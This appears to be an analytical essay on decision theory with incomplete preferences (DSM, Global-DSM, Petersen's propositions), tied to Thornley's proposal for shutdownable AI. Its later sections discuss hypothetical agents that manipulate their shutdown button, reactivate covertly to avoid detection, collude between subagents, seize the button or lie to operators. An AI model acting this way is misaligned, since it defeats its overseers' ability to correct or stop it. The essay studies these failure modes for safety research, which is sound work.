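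With this restriction, an agent that follows the rule always has a permissible choice, as long as its preferences are transitive and it can keep the outcome x it was heading for. Nothing in the old tree was better than x, or the agent would not have gone for it. If nothing new is better than x either, x is permissible. Otherwise, let y be a new outcome that is better than x and that nothing now available beats. By transitivity, any old outcome better than y would also be better than x, but no old outcome is, so y is permissible.

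Resolute agents face a similar problem, since a plan they settled on at the start may look mistaken once they know more. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that such an agent revise its prior beliefs when its awareness grows, then use the revised priors to reconsider its commitment. Global-DSM is a comparable approach for agents that replan at every step. The agent judges its options by what would have been acceptable at the start if it had already known about the choices it has now found.

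One could object that clause (ii) is harder to justify here than clause (b) is in a known tree. In a known tree, an agent that ends with A− has carried out a plan that was worse than another from the start. Kay never had a plan that included the five-day holiday, and she expected to get the course when she passed up the six-day one. If she now takes the five days, she is making a new decision in a situation she did not foresee. Gustafsson's view that the lost option is a sunk cost seems more natural in her case.

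However, no other rule could keep Kay's gap open and also protect her. As with DSM in a known tree, no rule that permits more than Global-DSM is opportunistic when preferences are transitive, because whatever Global-DSM forbids is worse than something the agent can still have or knew it could have had. A designer who cares more about keeping every gap open could apply DSM to each new tree on its own and accept that the agent will sometimes lose out.

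### Outcomes that no discovery can exclude

Clause (ii) can exclude an outcome only if the agent prefers something else to it, so some outcomes are safe from it whatever the agent discovers. Proposition 8 assumes transitive preferences and no chance events. Under those assumptions, choice under Global-DSM stays open through every form of awareness growth whenever the available outcomes are all unranked against each other and the agent prefers no other outcome, available or not, to any of them.

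"No outcome at all" covers everything the agent has preferences about, including outcomes that are not in its tree. This requirement is strong, but it makes the proof short. The available outcomes are unranked against each other, so none is better than another and all satisfy clause (i). An outcome fails clause (ii) only if the grand tree contains something better, and nothing better exists. The agent may therefore choose any available outcome.

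To work out how many outcomes are safe in this way, Petersen divides them into comparability classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, either preferring one or treating them as equally good, and has a gap between any two outcomes in different classes. Kay's holidays form one class and her painting course another. This division is possible only if comparability is transitive, meaning that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Transitive preferences do not guarantee this, so Petersen adds it as a separate assumption.

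By Proposition 9, the number of outcomes among which choice is guaranteed to stay open is at least the number of comparability classes. The proof takes a best outcome from each class, provided that each class has one. Nothing in the same class is better than this outcome, and the agent cannot compare it with anything in another class. So the agent prefers nothing to it, and neither clause of Global-DSM can ever exclude it. Each class has at least one such outcome, and more if several are tied for best.

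Corollary 2 applies this to a particular moment of choice. If the agent can choose among the best outcomes of, say, three classes, at least three of its options are permissible, no matter what it has passed up before. To prove this, Petersen first shows that the best outcomes of the classes are exactly those to which the agent prefers nothing. By Set Contraction, these outcomes remain permissible in every smaller set of options.

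*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites a "Proposition 10" for this bound in its closing discussion, but its numbered results stop at 9. The number is left over from an earlier version, where Proposition 8 was the claim that ordinary DSM is opportunistic under awareness growth. That claim is false if the agent applies DSM only to the new tree, because Kay could then take the five-day holiday.

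### How many gaps the guarantee covers

Petersen illustrates his result with outcomes that are pairs. The agent can compare two pairs only if their first members are the same, and then it prefers the one with the higher second member. He gives no numbers, but a small numerical example shows how much the result guarantees.

Let each outcome consist of a class and a number of coins. Class P has four outcomes, P1 to P4, class Q has seven, Q1 to Q7, and class R has two, R1 and R2. Within a class the agent prefers more coins to fewer, and it has a gap between any two outcomes from different classes. There are 13 outcomes, and the number of unranked pairs is

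4 × 7 + 4 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 50.

By Proposition 9, the gaps in the three pairs formed by P4, Q7 and R2 always stay open. For each of the other 47 pairs, some history can close the gap, and the same method works for all of them.

Take a pair of unranked outcomes x and y, where y is not the best in its class. Let y* be the best outcome in that class. The agent first sees a choice between y* and x. These are unranked, so it may go for x, and suppose it does. On arrival it discovers that it can keep x or switch to y. The two clauses then give the following results:

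- Clause (i) permits both, because x and y are the only outcomes available and the agent has a gap between them.
- Clause (ii) excludes y, because the grand tree contains y*, which the agent prefers to y.
- Clause (ii) does not exclude x, because the other outcomes in the grand tree are y* and y, and the agent cannot compare either of them with x.

So the agent must choose x. For example, an agent that turns down Q7 for P1 must keep P1 when it discovers that it could switch to Q6, even though it has no preference between P1 and Q6.

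When neither outcome is the best in its class, the same recipe also works with x and y swapped, so a different history can close the gap in the opposite direction.

| Unranked pair | Number of pairs | What a history can do |
|---|---|---|
| Both are best in their class | 3 | Nothing |
| Only one is best in its class | 20 | Make the best one mandatory |
| Neither is best in its class | 27 | Make either one mandatory |

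The guarantee therefore covers 6 per cent of the gaps, and the share shrinks as the classes grow. With three classes of a hundred outcomes each, the guarantee still covers only three of the 30,000 unranked pairs.

Proposition 9 sets a lower limit on how many outcomes stay open, but the article's summary confusingly says that the number of mutually incomparable options sets an upper limit on the amount of completion. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent with three classes could lose at most three outcomes or three pairs. The agent in the example loses more of both. Once it has had P4, Q7 and R2 available, the rule excludes the other ten outcomes from then on, and in each of the 20 pairs in the middle row of the table, only the best outcome remains permissible.

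The two statements are consistent if the upper limit is the total number of outcomes minus the lower limit. If at least three of 13 outcomes always stay open, discoveries can exclude at most ten. In general, with N outcomes and k classes, they can exclude at most N − k. More classes therefore lower the limit on completion, although the article's wording suggests the opposite.

The proportion of pairs is only one way to judge the guarantee. An agent that could choose from all 13 outcomes would be permitted to take only P4, Q7 or R2, so discoveries can never leave it with less freedom than it would have in that choice. If the agent can usually reach the best outcome in each class, the three protected pairs may be the only ones that matter to it, but if it usually has to settle for less, the guarantee covers few of its actual choices.

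### Why the order of discoveries matters

A history can close a gap, but it doesn't have to. Under Global-DSM, the agent in the example has to remember only the most coins it could have had in each class, and it can't choose an outcome in that class with fewer. A gap therefore closes when the agent passes up a good outcome and later discovers a worse one from the same class. If Kay had first chosen between the five-day holiday and the course, and then discovered the six-day holiday, she would have been free to choose both times.

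Suppose the agent holds P4 and discovers the seven outcomes in class Q one at a time, turning each one down. It is free to accept an outcome only if that outcome is the best so far. If the outcomes come in ascending order, it is free to accept all seven. If Q7 comes first, it is free to accept only Q7. If the order is random, the probability that it is free to accept the second outcome is one half, the third one third, and so on, so on average it has about 2.6 free choices out of seven. An agent with a long memory and a varied past will therefore find fewer and fewer of its gaps open, unless its opportunities keep improving.

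The results also apply to known trees, as Petersen points out for readers who reject his and Chen's conceptual argument. If no discovery can exclude an outcome under Global-DSM, DSM cannot exclude it in a tree the agent has known all along. Whenever two of P4, Q7 and R2 are available at the same node of a known tree, the agent may take either, so these pairs pass even the node test. The other 47 pairs can fail it. This happens when the agent knows from the start that it can either take y* or go on to a choice between x and y, as in the souring example.

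## What the guarantee assumes

Under Propositions 8 and 9, some gaps in an agent's preferences remain whatever the agent discovers. Both assume that the agent's preferences are transitive. An agent with intransitive preferences can lose out, as the second teacher did when she passed up Eve. The guarantee also depends on several other assumptions, some of which fail for quite ordinary preferences.

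### Comparability that is not transitive

Proposition 9 counts comparability classes, so it applies only if the outcomes divide into classes, which requires comparability to be transitive. Comparability can fail to be transitive even when preferences are transitive, as a simple case that Petersen does not discuss shows. Suppose an agent collects apples and oranges, and prefers one bundle to another exactly when the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of at least one. The agent prefers (2,1), meaning two apples and one orange, to both (2,0) and (0,1), so it can compare each of them with (2,1). But it has a gap between (2,0) and (0,1), so it cannot compare them with each other.

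Suppose no bundle can contain more than two apples or more than one orange. This leaves six bundles, and the agent prefers (2,1) to the other five. Only (2,1) is sure to stay permissible, so there is no pair of bundles between which the agent will always be free to choose. The gap between (2,0) and (0,1) can close as follows:

1. The agent sees a choice between (1,1) and (2,0). It has a gap between them, and it goes for (2,0).
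2. It discovers that it can swap (2,0) for (0,1).
3. It has passed up (1,1), which it prefers to (0,1), so it must keep (2,0).

A similar history makes (0,1) mandatory over (1,0). The third unranked pair, (2,0) and (1,1), is an exception. The only bundle better than either is (2,1), which is better than both, and an agent that follows the rule never turns it down. So no history can make one of the pair mandatory over the other, although both become impermissible whenever (2,1) is also available. If the agent can have up to nine of each fruit, there are 100 bundles and 2,025 unranked pairs, and for every pair except the pair (9,8) and (8,9), some history makes one bundle mandatory over the other.

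Comparability can also fail to be transitive harmlessly. Kay presumably prefers both the six-day holiday and the painting course to a summer at home, so she can compare staying at home with each of them, but she cannot compare the two with each other. This does not threaten her choice between her best holiday and the course, because she prefers nothing to either. Proposition 8 covers her case, since it does not require transitive comparability. An outcome she prefers to both, such as a summer with time for the holiday and the course, would cause harm.

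A limit on what the agent can have may prevent this harm. Suppose the agent that collects fruit can never have more than three pieces. Then it can get nothing better than (3,0), (2,1), (1,2) or (0,3), so it will always be free to choose among these four. Proposition 8 as stated requires that there be no outcome the agent prefers to them, but the proof needs only that the agent never encounter one. The limit has to be permanent, because if the agent might later be able to have a fourth piece, it might pass up (2,2) and then no longer be free to choose between (3,0) and (2,1).

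### Which preferences divide into classes

Most everyday gaps do not separate classes, because a large enough change to one option turns the gap into a preference. If Kay would choose six weeks at the beach over the course, then the six-week holiday is comparable with both the course and the six-day holiday. Those two are not comparable with each other, so her comparability is not transitive. In Thornley's example, there is a gap between pistachio and mint ice cream, but mint with raisins is comparable with both. This case is less serious than Kay's because mint with raisins is worse than both flavours, whereas six weeks at the beach is better than both of Kay's original options.

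Separate classes require gaps that no improvement or worsening, however large, can bridge. Thornley's proposal for shutdown requires such gaps. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth simplifies the proposal to two classes: outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button and outcomes in which nobody does. The agent ranks the outcomes within each class completely and has a gap between any two outcomes from different classes. Petersen accepts this description for the purposes of their discussion.

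Even here, the agent might have gaps within a class, for example if it cares about apples and oranges when nobody presses the button. Proposition 9 would then no longer apply, but part of its guarantee would still hold. As long as the agent never compares outcomes across the two classes, and each class contains an outcome with nothing better, at least one outcome from each class always remains permissible.

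Proposition 9 does not extend from comparability classes to what economists call maximal domains, because maximal domains can overlap. A maximal domain is a set of options that the agent ranks completely, and adding any other option to it would create a pair the agent cannot compare. Comparability classes are maximal domains that do not overlap. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello 2020) gives an example of overlapping maximal domains in which the options are the points of a square. The agent can compare two points only if they lie on the same curve from a certain family, and every curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. There are infinitely many curves, and each is a maximal domain, but they all share the top right corner, which the agent prefers to every other point. Counting maximal domains would therefore suggest infinitely many protected outcomes when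 there is only one.

Their article also leads to a limit on how many classes are possible when outcomes vary continuously. Call preferences continuous if, for any option x, the options at least as good as x include all their own limits, and so do the options that are at most as good as x. Every maximal domain is then closed, meaning that it too includes its limits. A set of outcomes that forms a single connected piece cannot be split into two separate closed parts, or into any larger finite number of them. So if the agent's preferences are continuous and its outcomes form one piece, it has either a single comparability class or infinitely many. (Gorno and Rivello also cite a theorem that David Schmeidler proved in 1971, by which somewhat stronger continuity conditions leave no gaps at all, unless the agent has no strict preferences.)

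If shutdown can come at any instant, for example, each instant may have its own class. Such an agent prefers a million coins to one coin if shutdown comes at noon either way, but has no preference between them if the shutdown times differ by a thousandth of a second. This is strange, though a designer may want it. If time comes in discrete steps, or if the classes depend only on whether someone presses the button, the outcomes no longer form a connected space and the difficulty disappears.

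### Classes without a best outcome

The proof of Proposition 9 takes a best outcome from each class. A finite class always has one, but an infinite class may not. Suppose one class contains P1, P2, P3 and so on without end, each better than the one before, and another contains Q1, Q2, Q3 and so on in the same way. Petersen's article does not work through such a case, but the same method can close the gap between, say, P5 and Q9. If the agent first chooses P5 over Q10 and can then switch to Q9, it must keep P5, because it has passed up Q10, which is better than Q9. The gap can also close the other way. If the agent first chooses Q9 over P6, it must then keep Q9 when offered P5. Since each class always has a better outcome to pass up, some history can close any given gap.

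These histories cannot close all the gaps at once. If the best outcomes the agent has passed up so far are P50 and Q80, it may still choose freely between any outcome from P50 upwards and any from Q80 upwards. So infinitely many gaps are open at every moment, although none is sure to stay open. In the discussion, Petersen makes the stronger claim that there will always be a set of options, such as X and Y, from which the agent "will always be able to choose either one". That claim requires at least two outcomes to which the agent prefers nothing. If only the Q class lacks a best outcome, the best P outcome is sure to stay permissible, but no Q outcome is.

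The class has to contain a best outcome. An upper limit on how good the outcomes can be does not guarantee this. For example, if the agent can fill a tank to one half, two thirds, three quarters and so on, but never completely, each outcome is worse than the next. A designer could ensure that there is a best outcome by capping the rewards at a level the agent can reach.

### Memory and stable preferences

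Global-DSM protects Kay from losing a day at the beach only if she remembers that she passed up the six-day holiday. The guarantee that some gaps in an agent's preferences stay open does not depend on memory, because forgetting only removes a reason for excluding an option, which never closes a gap.

An agent that falsely remembers passing up Q7 will refuse to switch from P1 to Q6, even though switching would do it no harm. But a false memory cannot rule out an outcome if the agent prefers no other outcome to it.

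With separate classes, the agent only has to remember the best outcome it has passed up in each class. The fruit collector may need to remember more. If it can have up to nine of each fruit, it may have passed up (8,0), (6,2), (4,4), (2,6) and (0,8). None of these five bundles is better than another, and each excludes a bundle that the others do not. For example, only (4,4) excludes (3,4).

The agent's preferences also have to stay the same. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states this as a condition, Preference Stability, for its results about chance events. The results on growing trees rely on it too, because they apply a single set of preferences before and after each discovery. If Kay comes to prefer the course to every holiday, the gap between them closes without contradicting any of the theorems. So the theorems show that following the rule will not close certain gaps while the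 agent's preferences stay the same, but not that the agent will keep those gaps.

A change of preference also makes the rule ambiguous. Suppose that, after signing up for the course, Kay comes to prefer five days at the beach to six. Because she passed up the six-day holiday, the rule excludes the five-day one under her old preferences, but under her new ones that is no reason to exclude it. The rule would have to specify which preferences count.

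Stability is especially demanding when an agent discovers outcomes it had never conceived of. Proposition 8 takes the agent's preferences about such outcomes as given, but the agent has to form those preferences when it discovers the outcomes, and it may prefer a new outcome to everything else in its class. An agent that had only thought of outcomes up to Q7 might discover Q8, and Q7 would then no longer be protected. An observer therefore cannot always tell from an agent's present preferences which outcomes are protected.

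### When outcomes accumulate

Petersen's agents care only about the final outcome. If an agent also cares how it gets there, one can include the route in the description of the outcome. But then the course after a change of booking is a different outcome from the course without one. Almost any growth of the tree would add new outcomes, so Proposition 7, which requires that no new outcomes be added, would rarely apply.

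Many agents carry out one task after another and keep what they get, so the final outcome is everything they have collected. Suppose the fruit collector faces ten tasks. The first offers 1 apple or 10 oranges, the second 2 apples or 9 oranges, and so on up to the tenth, which offers 10 apples or 1 orange. (The example is not Petersen's, though it extends his case of an agent that makes two choices and keeps both items.) Each task, taken separately, is a choice between two unranked bundles.

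If the agent knows about all ten tasks from the start, it has 1,024 plans, but only 11 are permissible. For example, a plan that accepts apples in the third task and oranges in the eighth yields three of each fruit from those two tasks, while switching both choices would yield eight of each. The same reasoning excludes every plan that takes apples in one task and oranges in a later one, so the agent can decide only when, if at all, to switch from oranges to apples.

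The agent has completed none of its preferences by the outcome test, since it can still reach all 11 totals that were maximal at the start. By the node test, it may have to close up to nine gaps in a row. Each permissible plan also matches the choices of an agent with a fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges, so some complete ranking fits whatever the agent does. Petersen answers a worry about larger worlds by pointing out that his results assume nothing about the tree's size or complexity. This is true of his results about final outcomes, but in this example, combining the tasks leaves the agent very little of the freedom it would have had in each task separately.

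The opposite happens if every task comes as a surprise. Suppose the agent has collected a bundle x, and a new task would bring its total to z. An option y that it passed up could exclude z only if the agent preferred y to z. But z contains everything in x and more, so the agent would also prefer y to x, and it would not have chosen x when y was available. Its past choices therefore never exclude anything, and all 1,024 plans are permissible. In general, a surprise can close a gap only if it offers the agent something that it does not like at least as much as what it already has, as when Kay can exchange her course for a shorter holiday.

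This freedom can leave the agent worse off. If it takes apples in the first five tasks and oranges in the last five, it ends up with 15 of each. The opposite choices would have given it 40 of each, and tossing a fair coin every time would give it 27.5 of each on average. An agent with complete preferences that wanted as many pieces of fruit as possible would take the larger number every time and end up with 40 of each, without foreseeing any of the tasks.

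Global-DSM does not prevent this loss, because the grand tree leaves out what the agent would have discovered after choices it did not make. By Petersen's definition, the agent has not failed to be opportunistic. But in the discussion he says that an agent's mistakes in such cases come from what it knows, not from its preferences, and that agents with complete preferences make mistakes in the same class of situations. That claim is too strong here, because a fixed exchange rate would have prevented the loss, as would knowing about all ten tasks.

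### Chance events

Propositions 7 to 9 apply only to trees without chance events. Petersen shows that agents following DSM still avoid money pumps in known trees with chance events. Proposition 3 extends Proposition 2's consistency result to naive agents if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Proposition 6 drops this condition for agents that combine DSM with backward induction. Propositions 3 and 6 both assume stable preferences and precise probabilities.

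Petersen left growing trees with chance events to later work, but suspected they would not change his main conclusions. He also noted that nobody had yet given a satisfactory full account of choice under unawareness, even for agents with complete preferences. The economist Peter Hammond, whose formal description of decision trees Petersen adapts, has since taken up a related problem. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond 2026) considers trees whose growth nobody can model accurately in full detail. It starts from the standard expected-utility maximiser, which has no preferential gaps.

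| Assumption | Result that uses it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive preferences | Propositions 8 and 9, Corollary 2 | The agent can end up with something worse than an outcome it passed up |
| Transitive comparability | Proposition 9, Corollary 2 | The outcomes do not divide into classes, and there may be no pair that is sure to stay open |
| A best outcome in each class | Proposition 9, Corollary 2 | If no class has one, some history can close any given gap, though others stay open |
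| Memory of options passed up | Proposition 2, and the protection that Global-DSM gives | The agent can take a loss, but no gap closes |
| Stable preferences | All the results about sequences of choices | A change of preference can close any gap |
| Preferences only over final outcomes | Proposition 7 | Almost any larger tree contains new outcomes, so the result rarely applies |
| No chance events | Propositions 7, 8 and 9, Corollary 2 | Petersen has no result for trees that both grow and contain chance events |

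## Critics on forced moves and shutdown

Petersen's theorems are partly a response to Wentworth and Lorell, who argued that an agent with preferential gaps would do better, by its own preferences, to close them in advance. Their argument doesn't depend on a trader exploiting the agent. If it is correct, a capable agent will remove its own gaps, and a designer can't rely on those gaps to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

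### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. They start with cheese and get three offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one. They accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, so pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to Kay's A+, A and B.

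The pair could do better with a contract. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Each does so with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Overall, they then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

Wentworth and Lorell give no frequencies, but one can calculate them by assuming that each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. There are 64 possible series of offers.

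| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give up their vetoes | John gives his up, David does so two times in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both simply give up their vetoes, they get anchovy less often, and David might mind this more than he values the extra pepperoni. But the randomised contract in the last column makes both better off however much they like each topping.

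Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. Such an agent can gain from a randomised completion of its preferences, so they expect it to keep making contracts, or modifying itself, until a utility function represents its behaviour. Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier, but Nate Soares later persuaded him that it was wrong. On shutdown, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps in an agent's preferences cannot provide safety unless someone finds a way around the argument.

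### What the argument assumes

The pair swaps its pizza only for one it ranks higher. Thornley calls this a myopic veto rule and points out that other rules are possible. Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule it keeps mushroom. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule it makes at least the first swap, so it never ends with mushroom. Petersen likewise replied that Wentworth and Lorell showed only that one way of choosing leads to missed gains, and that it doesn't follow that every agent that avoids missed gains maximises a utility function.

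Thornley then argued that if an agent knows which trades are coming, it can avoid the loss without closing its preferential gaps. If it doesn't know, it never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compares such a loss to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth and Lorell noticed that their traders are oddly short-sighted, since they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. They suggested that a designer or a training process might plan for a short-sighted agent. Thornley replied that a designer who wants gaps in an agent's preferences can try to leave them in, though he granted that training might make this difficult.

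He also showed that completing the agent's preferences helps such a designer only if some money pumps are more likely than others. Suppose that half the time B leads to a chance of A+, and half the time A leads to a chance of B+. A short-sighted agent that picks A with probability p misses A+ with probability 0.5p and B+ with probability 0.5(1 − p), so it misses a gain half the time whatever p is. If the first case happens 60 per cent of the time, making the agent always pick B reduces the probability of a missed gain to 40 per cent, and only foresight can reduce it further.

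### Whether small trees mislead

Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will get. He thought small decision trees hide this uncertainty by giving most trades a probability of zero. In Thornley's examples, the agent was indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and completing them. Wentworth suspected that this indifference also came from leaving out so many trades.

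The pizza example supports part of his point. When each offer is to swap whatever pizza the pair has, the veto rule never leaves the pair with a pizza worse than another it could have had in the same series of offers. The contract helps only because the pair knows the odds but not which offers it will get, so Petersen's results for certainty do not apply to it.

In his results for trees with chance events, dynamic strong maximality (DSM) compares whole plans by the probabilities they give to each outcome. It excludes the plan of keeping both vetoes, because John and David both prefer the odds in the last column of the table. They can get exactly those odds without a contract or randomising if they always swap mushroom for anchovy, and swap anchovy for pepperoni unless anchovy was the first offer and pepperoni is the last.

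As Thornley says, an agent that followed this plan would gain nothing by completing its preferences. But it would also choose anchovy over mushroom every time, although it prefers neither to the other, so Wentworth can fairly call that a completion.

Thornley replied to the point about chance that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and compare it with what it has. Let A be a career as an accountant, A+ the same career with one more dollar of salary, and B a career as a musician. Someone who chooses B may later get a chance to switch to A+, so choosing B is a lottery that probably ends in B and occasionally in A+. A person with a preferential gap between A and B may well also have one between A and this lottery, in which case choosing A is not a mistake.

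A commenter objected that A is a mistake, because the gamble sometimes gives something better than A and otherwise gives something unranked against it. This principle sounds reasonable, but Thornley showed that it leads to a circle of preferences. Let E be some uncertain event. By the principle, the agent must prefer:

- B to a gamble that gives B− if E happens and A+ if it doesn't;
- that gamble to A;
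- A to a gamble that gives A− if E happens and B+ if it doesn't;
- that second gamble to B.

The agent would therefore have to prefer B to itself, through a chain of three other options. The commenter suspected that the events had changed between comparisons, but the same event E works in all of them. So chance alone does not force the accountant to switch, and a critic needs a case like the pizza contract, where the probability of the unranked outcome stays the same.

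In reply to Wentworth, Petersen said that his results hold for trees of any size, but those results concern avoidable losses. Critics of the shutdown proposal worried more about forced moves, and a larger tree can contain more of them, as in the fruit collector's ten tasks.

### Wentworth's test

In the comments under Petersen's article, Wentworth eventually restated the problem in terms of what the agent does. A shutdownable agent that repeatedly gets chances to spend resources on having its shutdown button pressed or left unpressed should turn them all down. To be useful, it should still spend resources on getting better outcomes among those where the button is pressed, and among those where it isn't.

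An agent with complete preferences cannot pass this test if the offers are varied enough, because any indifference it has about the button disappears once one side offers more coins. Only a gap in its preferences explains why an agent would refuse such offers in both directions and still care about coins. Petersen broadly agreed that an agent would reveal such a gap by being both useful and shutdownable.

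His theorems test whether the agent may choose either of two options, which is much weaker than what Wentworth asks for. Suppose the agent has five coins with the button unpressed (U5) and can pay one coin to have it pressed, leaving it with four (P4). It has a gap between U5 and P4, so DSM permits it either to keep U5 or to pay. It can therefore fail Wentworth's test in a single choice, before any sequence of choices has closed a gap.

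DSM can even require the agent to pay when choices come in sequence. Suppose the agent can stop at U6 or go on to a choice between keeping U5 and paying a coin for P4. This is the souring example with coins, so if the agent goes on, it must pay to have the button pressed. Thornley had left open whether an agent that reliably takes B over A− after passing up A would also pay to move from A− to B, and in this tree an agent following DSM would.

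Petersen used free choice only as a sign that the agent has a gap, and expected Thornley's further conditions to make an agent with that gap behave correctly. The most important of these conditions, now called Neutrality, forbids an agent to give up anything in order to shift probability between different shutdown times.

Wentworth became fairly optimistic that a solution was possible. But he warned that giving an agent a different internal rule would not be enough, because the preferences an observer infers from its behaviour must also contain the gap and continue to contain it.

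### The trade from A to B to A+

A second commenter on Petersen's article turned the sweetening example into a series of trades. The agent holds A and knows that it can trade A for B and then B for A+. As in the original example, DSM does not let the agent keep A, so it must make the first trade despite the preferential gap between A and B.

If the button is unpressed in outcomes A and A+ and pressed in B, the agent will reliably act to change whether the button is pressed. The commenter imagined an agent that arranges to reactivate itself when conditions are better, then stays inactive for a while to avoid detection. Such behavior contradicts the hope that an agent with gaps in its preferences would seek better outcomes only within the class it starts in.

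Petersen replied that the agent may still end with A+ or B. Neither has become mandatory over the other, so the agent has no reason to shift probability between them. He had already said that DSM alone was never meant to ensure shutdown and that he had not yet formally worked out how it combines with Thornley's conditions. The commenter answered that the first move was still forced.

Petersen and the commenter agree about the tree, but Petersen applies the outcome test and the commenter applies the node test. The commenter's objection also applies to rules other than DSM. An agent that keeps A misses A+, so every opportunistic agent must make the first trade, whatever rule it follows. It must do so even for a fee, as long as A+ minus the fee is still better than A and the agent cannot get A+ for less.

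An agent that follows Wentworth and Lorell's veto rule, by contrast, refuses to trade A for B, so it passes Wentworth's test in this tree but misses A+. No agent can both take every sure gain and refuse every costly move between pressed and unpressed states, so a designer who wants Wentworth's test to hold at each step has to accept some missed gains.

How much this matters depends on what B stands for. If pressing the button shuts the agent down for good, it can't make a second trade. The case therefore arises only if the shutdown is temporary, or if B is just a step toward shutdown, such as scheduling one that the agent can later cancel. The agent then presses the button as a means to A+, which it prefers to A. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent to the button itself would do the same.

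The commenter also asked how the agent picks between A+ and B once both are permissible. It might favour whichever is in the same class as its starting point. An agent that starts with the button unpressed would then take whatever steps lead to the best unpressed outcome it can foresee, which may include preventing anyone from pressing the button. If it tossed a coin instead, it would aim for a pressed outcome half the time. Both methods are compatible with DSM but bad for shutdown.

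The commenter has shown that an agent following DSM will sometimes act on the button, and that its method of breaking ties can make this worse. Petersen has shown that the rule gives the agent no preference between the best outcome where the button is pressed and the best where it isn't, but an agent needs more than this lack of preference to be shutdownable.

### Collusion between subagents

Wentworth often describes an agent with gaps as a committee, like the pair sharing a pizza. For the shutdown proposal, he imagines two subagents, one that cares about outcomes with the button pressed and one that cares about outcomes with it unpressed. He worries that they will strike a deal under which the whole system works to have the button pressed when that is especially valuable to the first subagent, and to keep it unpressed when that is especially valuable to the second.

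A numerical example (not Wentworth's) shows how such a deal could work. Two situations are equally likely. In the first, the agent gets nine coins if someone presses the button and one if nobody does. In the second, the amounts are reversed. If the agent doesn't interfere, someone presses the button half the time in either situation. The agent can pay one coin to ensure that the button is pressed or to ensure that it isn't.

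| Plan | Chance that someone presses the button | Average coins if someone does | Average coins if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pay for a press in the first situation and to prevent one in the second | 1/2 | 8 | 8 |

If the agent wants as many coins as possible on average within each class, it prefers the second plan. The overall chance of a press is the same under both plans, so a gap between pressed and unpressed outcomes doesn't prevent this preference. DSM therefore forbids the agent to leave the button alone in both situations, and the agent may end up paying to manipulate the button every time.

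Petersen replied that his results do not rely on subagents, and that a single agent with incomplete preferences is not the same as a committee. Representing its preferences fully would require a subagent for every completion. Wentworth thought that fewer would be enough, and that a single agent would commit to whatever the committee would agree on, though he had not worked out the mathematics.

Petersen then asked for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to what it does under DSM. His theorems imply that there can't be one. The second commenter replied that this wasn't reassuring if the agent had nothing to gain from collusion because it was already colluding. The coin example supports the commenter, since DSM already excludes the plan that the deal would improve on. Petersen granted that collusion looks like the first major hurdle for anyone building an agent out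 of subagents.

The example depends on chance. The closest example under certainty is the fruit collector, because it can get more of both fruits by taking each where it is plentiful.

Thornley's conditions seem to block the deal if the agent applies them to one situation at a time. In the first situation, paying leaves the agent one coin worse off whether or not someone presses the button, so Neutrality forbids paying as long as both outcomes remain possible. If the agent instead applies Neutrality to whole plans covering both situations, it must prefer the plan that pays, and so it colludes.

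In the discussion, Thornley argued more generally that sequences of choices can turn gaps into preferences but cannot reverse preferences the agent already has. If it already prefers not to resist shutdown, closing its gaps will not change that. He assumes that the agent must give something up to resist. One commenter described cases where it might not have to. The agent may have spare time and nothing better to do than seize the button, or lying to its operators may take fewer resources than gathering true data.

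### Whether complete preferences would do as well

A commenter on LessWrong questioned what Petersen's theorems are useful for, even if they are all correct. The commenter argued that anyone who can build an agent that follows DSM can at least as easily build one with complete preferences, which doesn't need the rule. An agent with complete preferences would also be about as powerful, and often simpler and more natural. The commenter added that if an agent loses nothing by following DSM, a powerful agent that follows it will still tend to get what it prefers, which may differ from what its makers want.

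The claim about power is correct within a known decision tree, since an agent that maximises one completion of its preferences also avoids every sure loss. But that agent will usually have a preference about shutdown, which Thornley wants to prevent. The commenter partly conceded this, and thought DSM promising for agents that need unusual preferences, such as total indifference to being shut down.

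There is also some evidence that complete preferences are easier to produce than incomplete ones. As Thornley explains, if an agent in training can always tell what state it is in, at least one of its best policies never randomises. He counts an agent as lacking a preference only if it chooses randomly, so ordinary training may well produce complete preferences. To create gaps in an agent's preferences, he lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time and keeps the agent from observing or remembering its earlier choices. He regards this as a small adjustment, and he and his co-authors found that it works in simple agents, so the extra effort looks modest so far.

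Thornley does not assume that a powerful agent's goals are good. His standard example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. He presents his proposal as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

### Can an agent keep its gaps?

By 2025, Thornley held that preferential gaps are "maintainable" as well as possible and trainable, because an agent that sticks to its plan does not need to complete its preferences to guard against money pumps. He cites Petersen's article among the replies to those who think it does. Petersen's theorems support him for an agent that knows its decision tree.

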